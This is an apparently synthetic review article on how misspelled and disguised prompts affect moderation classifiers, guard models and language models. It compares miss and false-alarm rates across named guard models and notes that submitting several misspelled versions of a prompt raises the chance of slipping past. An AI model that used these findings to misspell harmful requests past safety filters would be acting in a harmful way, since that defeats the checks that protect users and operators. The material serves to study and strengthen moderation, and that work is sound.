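# Misspelled prompts, moderation classifiers and language models: who is confused, and by how much

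## What a misspelling changes for a filter and for a language model

A moderation classifier labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies that offer chatbots run these classifiers alongside the large language model that writes the answers, to catch requests the model should not fulfil. A jailbreak is an attempt to get the model to fulfil such a request despite its safety training and the filters around it. A misspelling (or typo) is a dropped, added, replaced or swapped letter in a word that a reader can still recognise. People who type quickly often make them, usually by accident.

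The classifier and the language model both process what the user typed, but a misspelling may affect one more than the other. If it reduces detection and comprehension equally, the model also has trouble understanding the requests that the classifier misses, and the misspelling makes little difference. If it reduces detection more, some requests go unflagged and still get a full answer.

### Where a chatbot can stop a request

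The input classifier is the first component that can stop a prompt, because it judges the prompt before the language model answers. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), a design for chatbots that look up documents before they reply, applies its first layer to the user's message before the software adds anything to it. An input classifier in this position receives each misspelling exactly as the user typed it. Many input classifiers are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to judge prompts or answers.

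If the prompt passes the filter, the language model receives the same misspelled text and may refuse it on its own. To do so, the model has to understand the text, and its safety training has to carry over to the odd spelling. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025), a catalogue of jailbreak techniques, adopts the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a request looks so unlike the examples in safety training that the training doesn't work. A model can therefore understand a misspelled prompt and still answer it when it would have refused the correctly spelled version. This change, or the reverse, is a refusal flip.

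As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, which are lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations instead of the words. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) use the simplest kind, which multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability of harm for each token. During training, they average the scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single extreme score can't cause a whole exchange to be flagged. If the model has already worked out which word the user meant by the layer where the probe sits, the misspelling may have little effect on the probe. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues more generally that monitors on activations can in many cases be harder to bypass than text filters because they depend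 on the model's own computation. This is a reason to expect probes to hold up under misspelling, but it is not experimental evidence that they do.

The output classifier comes last and reads the answer. Language models usually reply in standard spelling even to a badly typed question, so the user's misspelling does not directly affect this stage. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an exchange classifier, which first judges the prompt alone and then judges the answer in batches as the model writes it, with the prompt still in view. The misspelling can affect the first judgment, but later judgments can also use the answer as it begins to show how the model interpreted the request.

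According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), systems that combine several of these stages are increasingly common, but attackers still succeed at a high rate. In such a system, a misspelled request that gets past the input classifier must still get past the model's refusal and any check on the answer before it becomes a jailbreak. Tests of an input classifier alone therefore measure only the stage most vulnerable to misspellings.

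### How a misspelling breaks a word into pieces

Most current classifiers and language models do not work on letters directly. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up a vector, a list of numbers it learned for that token, and then works with the vectors. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) compares tokenisers to compression software because they keep common words whole and split rarer ones. Byte-pair encoding, a widely used method, builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols until the vocabulary is full.

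Every word in the sentence "Can the doctor see me on Monday?" is common, and a typical tokeniser with a large vocabulary would give each one a single token. If two letters are swapped and "doctor" becomes "doctro", the vocabulary has no entry for it, so the tokeniser splits it into fragments. Altıntaş and colleagues show that the tokeniser of GPT-4o produces "doct" and "ro", and that of Llama 3.2 produces "do", "ct" and "ro". The word has barely changed for a human reader, but the model now receives two or three vectors, none of which means much alone, instead of the one that stood for "doctor".

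Longer words can break into more pieces. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) use the example of "development", which is a single token in their vocabulary. Swapping two letters gives "develpoment", which splits into "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". When they insert an "f" instead, one of the pieces is "elf", an unrelated word. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) found that reordered letters lengthen the token sequence slightly more than other character errors do.

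Not every misspelling splits a word into several tokens. A tokeniser trained on web text may have "teh" as a single token because people type it so often. Some misspellings also produce another real word. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, and 6 of their 14 models answered incorrectly, even though both words are single tokens.

Language models have some practice at recognising a word in different forms, because even a correctly spelled word can reach them as any of several token sequences. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) list variants of "strawberry" that differ only in capitals, leading spaces and neighbouring punctuation, and count 22 distinct tokens across GPT-4's tokenisations of them. A model has to learn that all these sequences represent the same word, and misspellings add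 more sequences to learn.

Kaplan and colleagues examined how models combine the fragments of a split word. In the first layers, the model gathers information from the earlier fragments into the last one, and slightly later layers supply a representation of the whole word. The researchers took words that Llama2-7B, a fairly small model from 2023, holds as single tokens, broke them up, and checked at each layer whether the activations at the last fragment were closest to the original word's vector. The model recovered 93.2% of correctly spelled words split at arbitrary points in at least one layer, compared with 66% of words split by a typo. Splitting a word is therefore a modest problem for the model, and most of the loss comes from the wrong letters. The measure is strict, because a model may understand a sentence from its other words without reconstructing the damaged one.

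### Why a small classifier might lose more

A classifier only has to return a label, and it can often do so from a few words. *Adv-BERT* (2020) shows what happens when one of those words is misspelled. It used BERT, an early and small language model, to sort sentences by positive or negative sentiment, which BERT did correctly 92.9% of the time. One typo in the word that mattered most to the decision cut accuracy to 69.0%, while one in a random word cut it to about 86% and one in the word that mattered least cut it to 91.7%. The 69.0% figure comes from a deliberate search for the worst place to put a typo, so the 86% figure is a better guide to the effect of an accidental one.

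Imagine a filter that flags messages about medical appointments and relies heavily on the word "doctor". The typo "doctro" removes most of its evidence. A language model answering the same message can still use "see me on Monday" to infer that somebody wants an appointment. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) found signs that models repair typos using both neighbouring fragments and the wider sentence. They gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"), using only items that each model got right when the spelling was clean. They then inserted a stray character into the most informative word, for example changing "young" to "youneg", which splits into "you" and "neg". The Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) still answered 86%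 correctly, compared with 93% for the 9-billion version and 95% for the 27-billion version.

Tsuji and colleagues tried to switch off the repair of typos by silencing the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to them. The smallest model's score fell from 86% to 73% on misspelled definitions, but also from 100% to 84% on clean ones. These models seem to repair misspellings with much of the same machinery they use for ordinary reading, rather than with a separate spelling checker. This is a reason to expect the repair to improve as the reading does.

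Model size made a larger difference when Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, left the letters of school mathematics problems unchanged but made every character a separate token. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.0%, while that of Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth of the parameters, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Operators have good reason to choose small classifiers, since a classifier has to run on every message. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's filters raised computing costs by 23%, which limited its use.

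The hypothesis is that misspellings reduce a moderation classifier's detection more than they reduce the language model's comprehension, because the classifier is smaller and its decision depends on fewer words. None of the experiments above tests this, and there are at least three reasons to doubt it.

One objection is that model size may matter less than it appears to. Altıntaş and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and found that they lost 26%, 26% and 22% of their accuracy on altered text. They conclude that tokeniser design matters more than scale. But they make an exception for noise, the category in which they place typos, so the objection is weakest for misspellings.

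Guard models are a more serious reason for doubt because they are themselves language models and should inherit some of the ability to recognize a misspelled word. Some are built from capable models. Anthropic, for example, fine-tuned its exchange classifiers from its Claude Haiku models. BERT in 2020 is therefore a poor stand-in for guard models, and their miss rates on misspelled prompts have to be measured directly.

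Classification may also be easier than replying. A filter for medical appointments only needs to identify a message's general topic, so a misspelled "Monday" doesn't affect it, but a language model that needs the day to book the appointment may book the wrong one.

### Ordinary misspellings and disguised spelling

*TextFlint* (2021), a toolkit for testing language software, separates several sources of error that readers barely notice. Some are habitual misspellings ("difinately" for "definitely"), some are single-letter slips ("Irland" for "Ireland"), and some come from hitting a neighbouring key ("worf" for "word"). It also includes mistakes by software that reads scanned pages, such as "l1ke" for "like".

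Disguised spelling is a deliberate change to a word's appearance, such as using look-alike characters from another alphabet, replacing letters with digits, or adding spaces. The text alone does not always show whether a change was deliberate, because a scanner can produce "l1ke" by accident and a person can type "doctro" on purpose.

Disguised words and typos still need different remedies. Character folding, which maps look-alike characters to ordinary letters and closes up spaced-out words, can undo many disguises but does nothing for "doctro", whose letters are all ordinary. Repairing that word requires guessing which word the writer meant. *TokSuite* illustrates how specific a remedy can be. On text in decorative Unicode characters, its 14 models lost an average of 53% of their accuracy, but the model whose tokeniser converts such characters to plain ones lost only 11%. On English typos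 and similar noise, the same model lost 12%, close to the average of 15%.

Giarrusso and colleagues group misspellings with character substitutions under "surface obfuscation" and list word splitting separately. This grouping makes sense for their purpose because they study attacks, so every misspelling in their scheme is intentional. But an operator couldn't tell which remedy to install from a single success rate for the whole group.

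### Counting the errors

A moderation classifier's miss rate is the share of unsafe prompts that it labels safe, and its detection rate is the share that it labels unsafe. Its false alarm rate is the share of safe prompts that it labels unsafe. Most classifiers score each prompt and flag those above a threshold, so an operator can always reduce misses by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

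Because of this trade-off, comparing miss rates alone can mislead. The invented counts below describe one classifier on 200 unsafe and 1,000 safe prompts, first with clean spelling and then with misspellings in both groups.

| Spelling and threshold | Unsafe prompts missed (of 200) | Miss rate | Safe prompts flagged (of 1,000) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, original threshold | 20 | 10% | 10 | 1% |
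| Misspelled, original threshold | 30 | 15% | 50 | 5% |
| Misspelled, raised threshold | 60 | 30% | 10 | 1% |

At the original threshold, misspellings raise the classifier's miss rate from 10% to 15% and make it flag five times as many safe prompts. Once the operator raises the threshold to bring false alarms back to 1%, the miss rate reaches 30%. At that false alarm rate, the classifier detects 90% of harmful prompts in clean text and 70% in misspelled text, which is a fairer comparison than one at the original threshold.

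Operators set this rate low in practice. Cunningham and colleagues chose the thresholds in their first comparison so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. In a million conversations, that would be a thousand refusals, presumably nearly all of harmless users. A test that allows a classifier 5% false alarms gives little information about how it would perform under such a limit.

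### The two measurements

To test the hypothesis, a researcher needs to measure the loss of detection and the loss of comprehension. Both can be calculated the way Altıntaş and colleagues calculate the loss of accuracy, as the clean result minus the misspelled result, divided by the clean result. In the invented example, detection falls from 90% to 70%, a loss of 22%. The closest measure of comprehension is intent preservation, which is whether the model interprets the misspelled prompt as the same request as the clean one. Accuracy on ordinary questions is a common substitute. The rate at which the model answers is a poor substitute, because a model that refuses may have fully understood the prompt.

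Both measurements should come from the same prompts with the same misspellings. Suppose the language model understands all 200 unsafe prompts when they are spelled correctly and 190 when they are misspelled, a loss of 5%. The classifier misses 60 of the misspelled prompts at the fixed false alarm rate. If the ten that the model misreads are all among those 60, then 50 prompts are both missed and understood. If none are, the number is 60. Averages from two separate studies cannot show how many prompts both systems fail on, and they leave much more room for error when one study misspells a single word per prompt and the other misspells every third word.

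Laboratory studies measure how misspellings affect a classifier's detection and a language model's comprehension. Most test only one of these, usually on different prompts from those used to test the other, but a smaller group measures both together. Observations of real use show how often people misspell without intending to deceive. Trials of remedies show how much detection recovers when the spelling is corrected or the classifier is trained on misspelled text.

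## Laboratory tests of moderation models on misspelled prompts

Researchers were already testing moderation classifiers on misspelled text when these classifiers were mainly used to find abusive posts. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short English sentences for testing hate speech detectors, divided into 29 groups that each test one ability. Five groups contain hateful sentences with altered spelling. Two of these use ordinary misspellings, one with swapped neighbouring letters and the other with missing letters. A harmless sentence with swapped letters would be "I raelly can't stand cauliflower."

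The team tested two commercial filters, Perspective (from Google's Jigsaw unit) and SiftNinja (from Two Hat), and two copies of BERT that it had fine-tuned on different collections of tweets. The table shows the share of hateful sentences that each classifier detected. The correctly spelled sentences are the group that expresses hatred most openly.

| Classifier | Correct spelling | Swapped letters | Missing letters |
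|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 98.6% | 88.7% | 74.3% |
| BERT, first set of tweets | 88.6% | 69.9% | 59.3% |
| BERT, second set of tweets | 90.7% | 58.6% | 47.9% |
| SiftNinja | 7.9% | 11.3% | 0.0% |

SiftNinja detected so little of the correctly spelled hate that its detection rate could hardly fall. The other three models detected clearly less hate in the misspelled groups, but spelling may not explain the whole difference, because the groups do not contain the same sentences. Perspective detected 89.5% of the hateful sentences in the test set, so its result for swapped letters is close to its average.

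Röttger and colleagues concluded that all four classifiers relied too heavily on particular keywords. Perspective, for example, correctly passed only 3.8% of the sentences in which a negation makes a hateful statement harmless. A classifier that flags a keyword despite the "no" in front of it is likely to perform worse when somebody misspells the keyword.

The test set has no misspelled harmless sentences, so a classifier that flagged every misspelled sentence would have got a perfect score on the spelling tests.

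### One typo in every keyword

*On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 15 models on unsafe and safe prompts. Thirteen are guard models, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian. The other two are Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, with two different sets of moderation instructions. The models have between 1.5 and 9.2 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 8B accounted for 56% of all guard model downloads from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, as of February 2025.

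The unsafe prompts came from SimpleSafetyTests, a public collection of 100 plainly harmful requests. The researchers added 100 safe prompts as a control. They used a program called KeyBERT to pick out the keywords of each prompt and then put one random typo into every keyword. They made five versions of each prompt:

- one with a letter missing from each keyword
- one with an extra letter in each
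- one with a wrong letter in each
- one with two neighbouring letters swapped in each
- one with a mixture of these errors

The extra and wrong letters came from neighbouring keys on a US keyboard, as if somebody's finger had slipped. If the keywords of "Can the doctor see me on Monday?" are "doctor" and "Monday", the version with wrong letters might be "Can the doctpr see me on Mondsy?"

Each range in the table below runs from the lowest to the highest result among the five versions. For the worst case, an unsafe prompt counts as missed if the model missed any of its five versions.

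| Model | Miss rate, clean | Miss rate, misspelled | Miss rate, worst case | False alarm rate, clean | False alarm rate, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 40–62% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 0–1% | 2% | 1% | 7–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1% | 0–1% | 1% | 1% | 9–19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 1–4% | 5% | 1% | 10–27% |
| Llama Guard | 14% | 16–34% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
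| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 17–33% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3% | 11–23% | 44% | 1% | 2–3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 6–13% | 20% | 0% | 0–2% |
| Llama Guard Defensive (Nvidia) | 0% | 1–16% | 24% | 1% | 1–3% |
| Llama Guard Permissive (Nvidia) | 6% | 10–24% | 39% | 0% | 1–2% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 15–34% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 13% | 16–29% | 50% | 0% | 0–1% |
| Mistral 7B with MD-Judge's instructions | 2% | 7–22% | 36% | 0% | 0–1% |
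| ShieldGemma 2B | 26% | 33–42% | 56% | 0% | 0–1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 34–43% | 48% | 0% | 0% |

Apart from the four Granite Guardian models, every model missed more prompts in each misspelled version than in clean spelling. On average, these 11 models missed 9% of the clean prompts, 15% of those with extra letters, 23% of those with missing letters, and 26% of those with wrong or swapped letters. Extra letters may raise the miss rate least because they leave all the original letters in the right order.

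With mixed errors, the average detection rate of the 11 models fell from 91% to 77%. Their false alarm rates on safe prompts stayed at 3% or below.

The researchers also tested disguised spelling. When they broke up the keywords with spaces or full stops, Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 2% to 4% of unsafe prompts, fewer than with any kind of ordinary typo. Llama Guard 3 1B missed 18% to 26%, about as many as with ordinary typos. A model that handles one kind of misspelling well may therefore handle the other badly, so ordinary typos are not simply a milder form of disguised spelling.

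### How much a random typo matters

In their discussion, Bassani and Sanchez emphasise the worst case and call the 20% figure for Llama Guard 3 8B a cause for significant concern. This figure is much higher than the effect of a random typo, because a prompt counts as missed if the model misses any one of its five versions.

Llama Guard 3 8B missed 11 prompts with missing letters, 6 with extra letters, 13 with wrong letters, 9 with swapped letters and 8 with mixed errors, a total of 47 misses in 500 attempts, or 9.4%. The misses involved 20 of the 100 prompts, and the model caught the other 80 in every version. Somebody who submits one misspelled version of a prompt would get past this model about 9% of the time. The 20% figure applies to somebody who submits all five versions and needs only one to succeed.

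The misses also overlap a great deal. If the five results for each prompt were independent, the worst-case figure would be about 39%. The actual figure is about half that, which suggests that only a minority of prompts are vulnerable to typos in general.

Even 9% probably overstates the effect of accidental typos, because the researchers misspelled every keyword. Most accidental typos leave at least some of the important words intact, and typos of that kind did much less damage in the *Adv-BERT* experiment. But the researchers added only one typo to each keyword, and a very careless typist may make more.

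A sample of 100 prompts also leaves a good deal of statistical uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion. For a proportion p in a sample of n, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 20 misses in 100 prompts, p is 0.20 and the formula gives 0.211 ± 0.078. The true worst-case miss rate on similar prompts could therefore be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. For the 8 misses with mixed errors, the interval is 4% to 15%. For the single miss in clean spelling, it is 0.2% to 5.4%.

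The last two results may reflect a real difference even though their intervals overlap slightly. Both come from the same 100 prompts, so a paired test makes better use of the data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compares guard models with McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two results disagree. For misses to rise from 1 to 8, either 7 prompts changed from caught to missed and none changed back, or 8 changed and 1 changed back. If typos had no effect, changes in both directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 1.6% of the time in the first case and 3.9% in the second. The effect of mixed errors on Llama Guard 3 8B is therefore probably real. For extra letters, where misses rose from 1 to 6, the probability is at least 6%, so that version alone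 provides weaker evidence.

These calculations cover uncertainty about the prompts but not about the typos. The researchers describe adding one random typo of the chosen kind to each keyword. A different draw could have damaged other letters and given somewhat different results.

### Fewer misses, more false alarms

The Granite Guardian models missed almost no unsafe prompts, misspelled or not, but they also flagged safe prompts. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged 3% of the safe prompts when they were spelled correctly and between 40% and 62% when they contained typos. The other three Granite models flagged between 7% and 27%.

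A model can achieve a low miss rate on misspelled prompts either by recognising the words despite the typos or by flagging prompts for bad spelling, whatever they ask for. The second method is of little use to an operator because it blocks ordinary users who type badly.

Granite Guardian 3 2B seems to respond to both bad spelling and harmful content. If it responded only to spelling, it would flag safe and unsafe prompts equally often, but with mixed errors it flagged 50% of the safe prompts and 100% of the unsafe ones. If bad spelling alone triggers a flag half of the time, the model could catch the remaining unsafe prompts, about 50, only by recognising what they ask for, and it caught all of them. Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, a later version of the same size, separated the two groups much better, flagging 10% of the safe prompts and 99% of the unsafe ones.

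The tests on disguised spelling also suggest that these models do not simply flag everything that looks odd. Granite Guardian 3 8B flagged all of the unsafe prompts under two disguises that a person would probably find equally strange, but its results on safe prompts were very different. When the researchers put spaces between the letters of each keyword, it flagged 1% of the safe prompts, so it apparently had no trouble with the text. When they replaced letters with similar-looking characters, it flagged 92% of them, so its answer gave almost no information about whether a request was safe.

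Bassani and Sanchez suggest that the Granite models learned to label disguised keywords as unsafe regardless of the prompt's meaning. According to the published descriptions of the 15 models, only Granite Guardian and MD-Judge had adversarial attacks in their training data. If most oddly spelled examples in such data are harmful, a model can learn to associate the spelling itself with harm. However, MD-Judge missed 15% to 34% of misspelled unsafe prompts and flagged no misspelled safe ones, so training on attacks does not always have this effect.

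The study reports yes-or-no labels at only one threshold, so it cannot distinguish between two possible effects of typos. The underlying scores would give a clearer answer. Typos might raise every prompt's score by a similar amount, so that many safe prompts cross the threshold but still score lower than the unsafe ones. An operator could then fix most of the problem by raising the threshold. If typos instead mixed up the scores of safe and unsafe prompts, a higher threshold would make the classifier miss unsafe prompts again.

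Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends mainly on how many messages are harmful. If 10 of 1,000 messages with typos in every keyword were unsafe, then at the rates for mixed errors, Granite Guardian 3 2B would catch all 10 and also flag 495 safe ones. Llama Guard 3 8B would catch about 9 of the 10 and would probably flag few safe messages, since it flagged none of the 100 safe prompts with mixed errors.

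The control group of 100 safe prompts is too small to give a more precise estimate. If a model flags none of them, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%. The group is large enough to reveal a problem the size of Granite Guardian's, but not to confirm that another model meets a limit as low as the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues used.

### Newer guard models

Most of these guard models date from 2023 and 2024. The closest test of newer ones is in Russian. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared 15 guard models, including their own, on harmful and harmless Russian requests with matching topics. They altered each request in eight ways. Two insert or replace symbols at random, the closest the study comes to ordinary misspellings. The others change capital letters, write Russian in Latin letters, imitate a keyboard set to the wrong language,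 or rewrite the request informally. For other companies' models, they report only the combined result for all eight changes, so the figures below do not measure typos separately.

| Guard model | Miss rate, clean | Miss rate, altered | False alarm rate, clean | False alarm rate, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 9% | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
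| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 32% | 27% | 9% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Twelve of the 15 models missed more harmful requests after the changes. The exceptions were the three Llama Guard models, which missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The clearest case was Llama Guard 4, whose miss rate fell from 38% to 16% while its false alarm rate rose from 7% to 24%. The comparison of false alarms is approximate because the clean figures come from a larger group of harmless requests. Still, altering a request is unlikely to make it easier to understand, so Llama Guard 4 probably became more likely to flag text in general, much as Granite Guardian did with English typos.

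The researchers give separate results for each change only for their own model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. It missed 4% of the clean harmful requests, 10% of those with inserted symbols and 12% of those with replaced symbols. It also wrongly flagged 5% of a set of harmless requests in clean text, 8% of the same set with inserted symbols and 13% with replaced symbols. The model was trained on both kinds of change, so a model without that training might do worse. Its highest miss rate, 31%, was on informal rewriting, which changes the wording as well as the spelling and which the researchers had left out of the training data.

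Oblakov and colleagues also had difficulty reducing both kinds of error at once. They added training data in six rounds, and changes that helped the model catch altered harmful requests repeatedly made it flag more altered harmless ones, or changes that reduced false flags made it miss more harmful requests. They used the same small model size in all of these experiments, so the results can't show whether a larger model would have the same trade-off.

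### Whether a larger guard model is enough

If guard models miss misspelled prompts because they are small, a larger model from the same family should do better. Models in a family are useful to compare because they usually share a developer, a purpose and much of their training.

In the English tests, the Llama Guard 3 models fit this expectation. Mixed errors raised the miss rate of the 1B model from 3% to 23% and that of the 8B model from 1% to 8%. The larger model also did better on each of the other four versions of the prompts.

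The larger ShieldGemma model was not consistently better than the smaller one. With mixed errors, the miss rate rose from 26% to 33% for the 2B version and from 28% to 40% for the 9B version. The larger model did better only in the worst case, where it missed 48% of the prompts and the smaller one missed 56%. With 100 prompts, these differences are too small to show that either size is better, but there is no sign of the large improvement seen in Llama Guard 3.

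IBM's Granite Guardian models missed hardly any unsafe prompts, so the useful comparison is their false alarm rates. In version 3, the 2B model flagged 50% of safe prompts with mixed errors and the 8B model flagged 11%. In version 3.1, the 2B model flagged 10% and the 8B model flagged 12%. Updating the 2B model to version 3.1 therefore reduced false alarms about as much as switching to the larger version 3 model.

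The Russian tests are similarly mixed. The changes raised YuFeng-XGuard's miss rate by 19 percentage points at 0.6B but by only 11 at 8B. Qwen3Guard's rose by 7 points at 0.6B, 9 at 4B and 7 at 8B. Its larger versions missed fewer altered requests mainly because they already missed fewer clean ones. The largest model in the study, OpenGuardrails-Text with 15 billion parameters, missed 40% of the altered requests.

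Instructions can change a model's miss rate even when its size stays the same. With the instructions written for MD-Judge, Mistral 7B missed 2% of clean prompts and 17% of those with mixed errors. With the other instructions, it missed 13% and 27%. The mixed errors added about 15 percentage points in both cases.

MD-Judge is a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned for moderation, yet it missed 25% of the prompts with mixed errors, compared with 17% for the general-purpose Mistral model using the same instructions. MD-Judge also did worse on the other four versions, by 8 to 13 points. Neither model flagged more than 1% of safe prompts in any version. The two models may be based on different releases of Mistral, so this is not a controlled test of fine-tuning, but it suggests that a guard model may lose some of the original model's ability to cope with typos.

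Size therefore helps in some families and makes little difference in others. All but one of these models have fewer than 13 billion parameters, and the companies that run the largest chatbots could use much larger classifiers. The trend within Llama Guard 3 suggests that larger classifiers might do better, but the results for ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard make that uncertain.

### Limits of these tests

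The 100 unsafe prompts in the English study are unusually easy to recognise. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only one of them in clean spelling, and Oblakov and colleagues got the same result when they ran it on SimpleSafetyTests. On a broader mixture of benchmarks, *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. A typo may have a larger effect on less obvious prompts, because their scores are closer to the threshold and a small change could move them below it. Bassani and Sanchez warn that models might do worse on subtler requests, and that good results on their test should not count as proof of general robustness.

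The prompts are also public, so developers may have included them in training data, deliberately or not. Young found that Qwen3Guard 8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from published collections but only 33.8% of the prompts written for that study. Familiarity may not explain the whole gap, because the new prompts also disguise their purpose more carefully, for example as academic research or company business. But if a guard model has learned the wording of a public prompt, a typo may make that prompt harder to recognize. Typos would then increase misses more on public prompts than on unfamiliar ones.

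The results for English do not transfer directly to other languages. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 43% of the unaltered harmful requests in Russian, so spelling was not its main problem in that language. Typos also take different forms in different writing systems. In Korean, people type individual letters that the computer combines into syllable blocks, and a slip can produce a different valid syllable or leave a letter on its own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most robustness benchmarks focus on English and do not include such errors. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapted the earlier hate speech spelling tests to Arabic and Mandarin, but it tested hate speech detectors rather than guard models.

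Neither study of guard models included commercial moderation services. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) tested four of them, from OpenAI, Google, Clarifai and the Perspective project, by asking a language model to reword comments without changing their meaning. For three of the four services, most of the comments originally labelled unsafe were labelled safe after the rewording. These results are weak evidence about typos, because rewording differs from misspelling and a language model may soften a comment when it rewrites it. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers can also evade detectors already in use, including products from Microsoft and Meta.

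All of these classifiers take text as input, so the results may not apply to probes. Probes need separate tests, like those *Latent Undertow* (2026) ran with ordinary typing errors.

Bassani and Sanchez state that most language models can understand text with such errors, but they did not measure this or send the misspelled prompts to a chatbot. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 13 of the 100 prompts with wrong letters, and a chatbot behind it could give harmful answers to anywhere from 0 to 13 of them.

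## Laboratory tests of how well language models read misspelled text

A misspelled request that gets past a moderation classifier is only a problem if the language model behind it can still understand it. Bassani and Sanchez assumed that models could do this when they tested guard models. Other researchers have measured it, mostly by giving models the same exam questions with and without misspellings and counting the correct answers. The questions are harmless, so the models have no reason to refuse, and a drop in accuracy usually means that they misread the question or reasoned less well about it.

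### Arithmetic problems split into single characters

Zhuo and colleagues tested the effect of splitting words without misspelling them by making every character a separate token. They ran nine models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The last column of the table gives the loss as a share of each model's normal accuracy.

| Model | Normal tokens | One character per token | Loss |
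|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 91.4% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6% | 91.5% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9% | 86.4% | 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% | 16% |

Every Qwen3 model with at least 4 billion parameters kept 93% or more of its accuracy, although almost no words were in their usual form. The two smallest models did much worse. Size does not fully explain the differences, because Llama 3.1 8B lost more than twice as much accuracy as Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-4B kept about as much of its accuracy as Llama 3.1 70B.

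Models in the size range of Bassani and Sanchez's guard models lost between 5% and 31% here, while those with 14 billion parameters or more lost between 3% and 6%. A small classifier in front of a large chatbot could therefore be at a disadvantage, as the hypothesis predicts. The size of the disadvantage depends on the model the classifier is built from. For example, Qwen3-4B lost only about two percentage points more than Qwen3-32B.

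The researchers also read the models' worked answers, which neither mentioned the odd tokens nor rewrote the problem in normal form before solving it. The models therefore apparently put the words together internally, which fits what Kaplan and colleagues found about split words. But Kaplan and colleagues also found that most of the damage from a typo comes from the wrong letters, and these problems contain no wrong letters.

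### Problems with inserted characters

In a harsher test, Zhuo and colleagues inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark. They wanted to stop candidates in online exams from pasting questions into a chatbot. A person sees a normal question, but the chatbot also receives the hidden characters. The table shows the share of arithmetic problems that five models solved.

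| Model | No insertions | One per character | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning first | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning first | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B solved 88.3% of the problems when each character was a separate token, but 10.0% when a hidden character followed each one. Evidently, a model can be good at joining fragments and still be very poor at ignoring noise.

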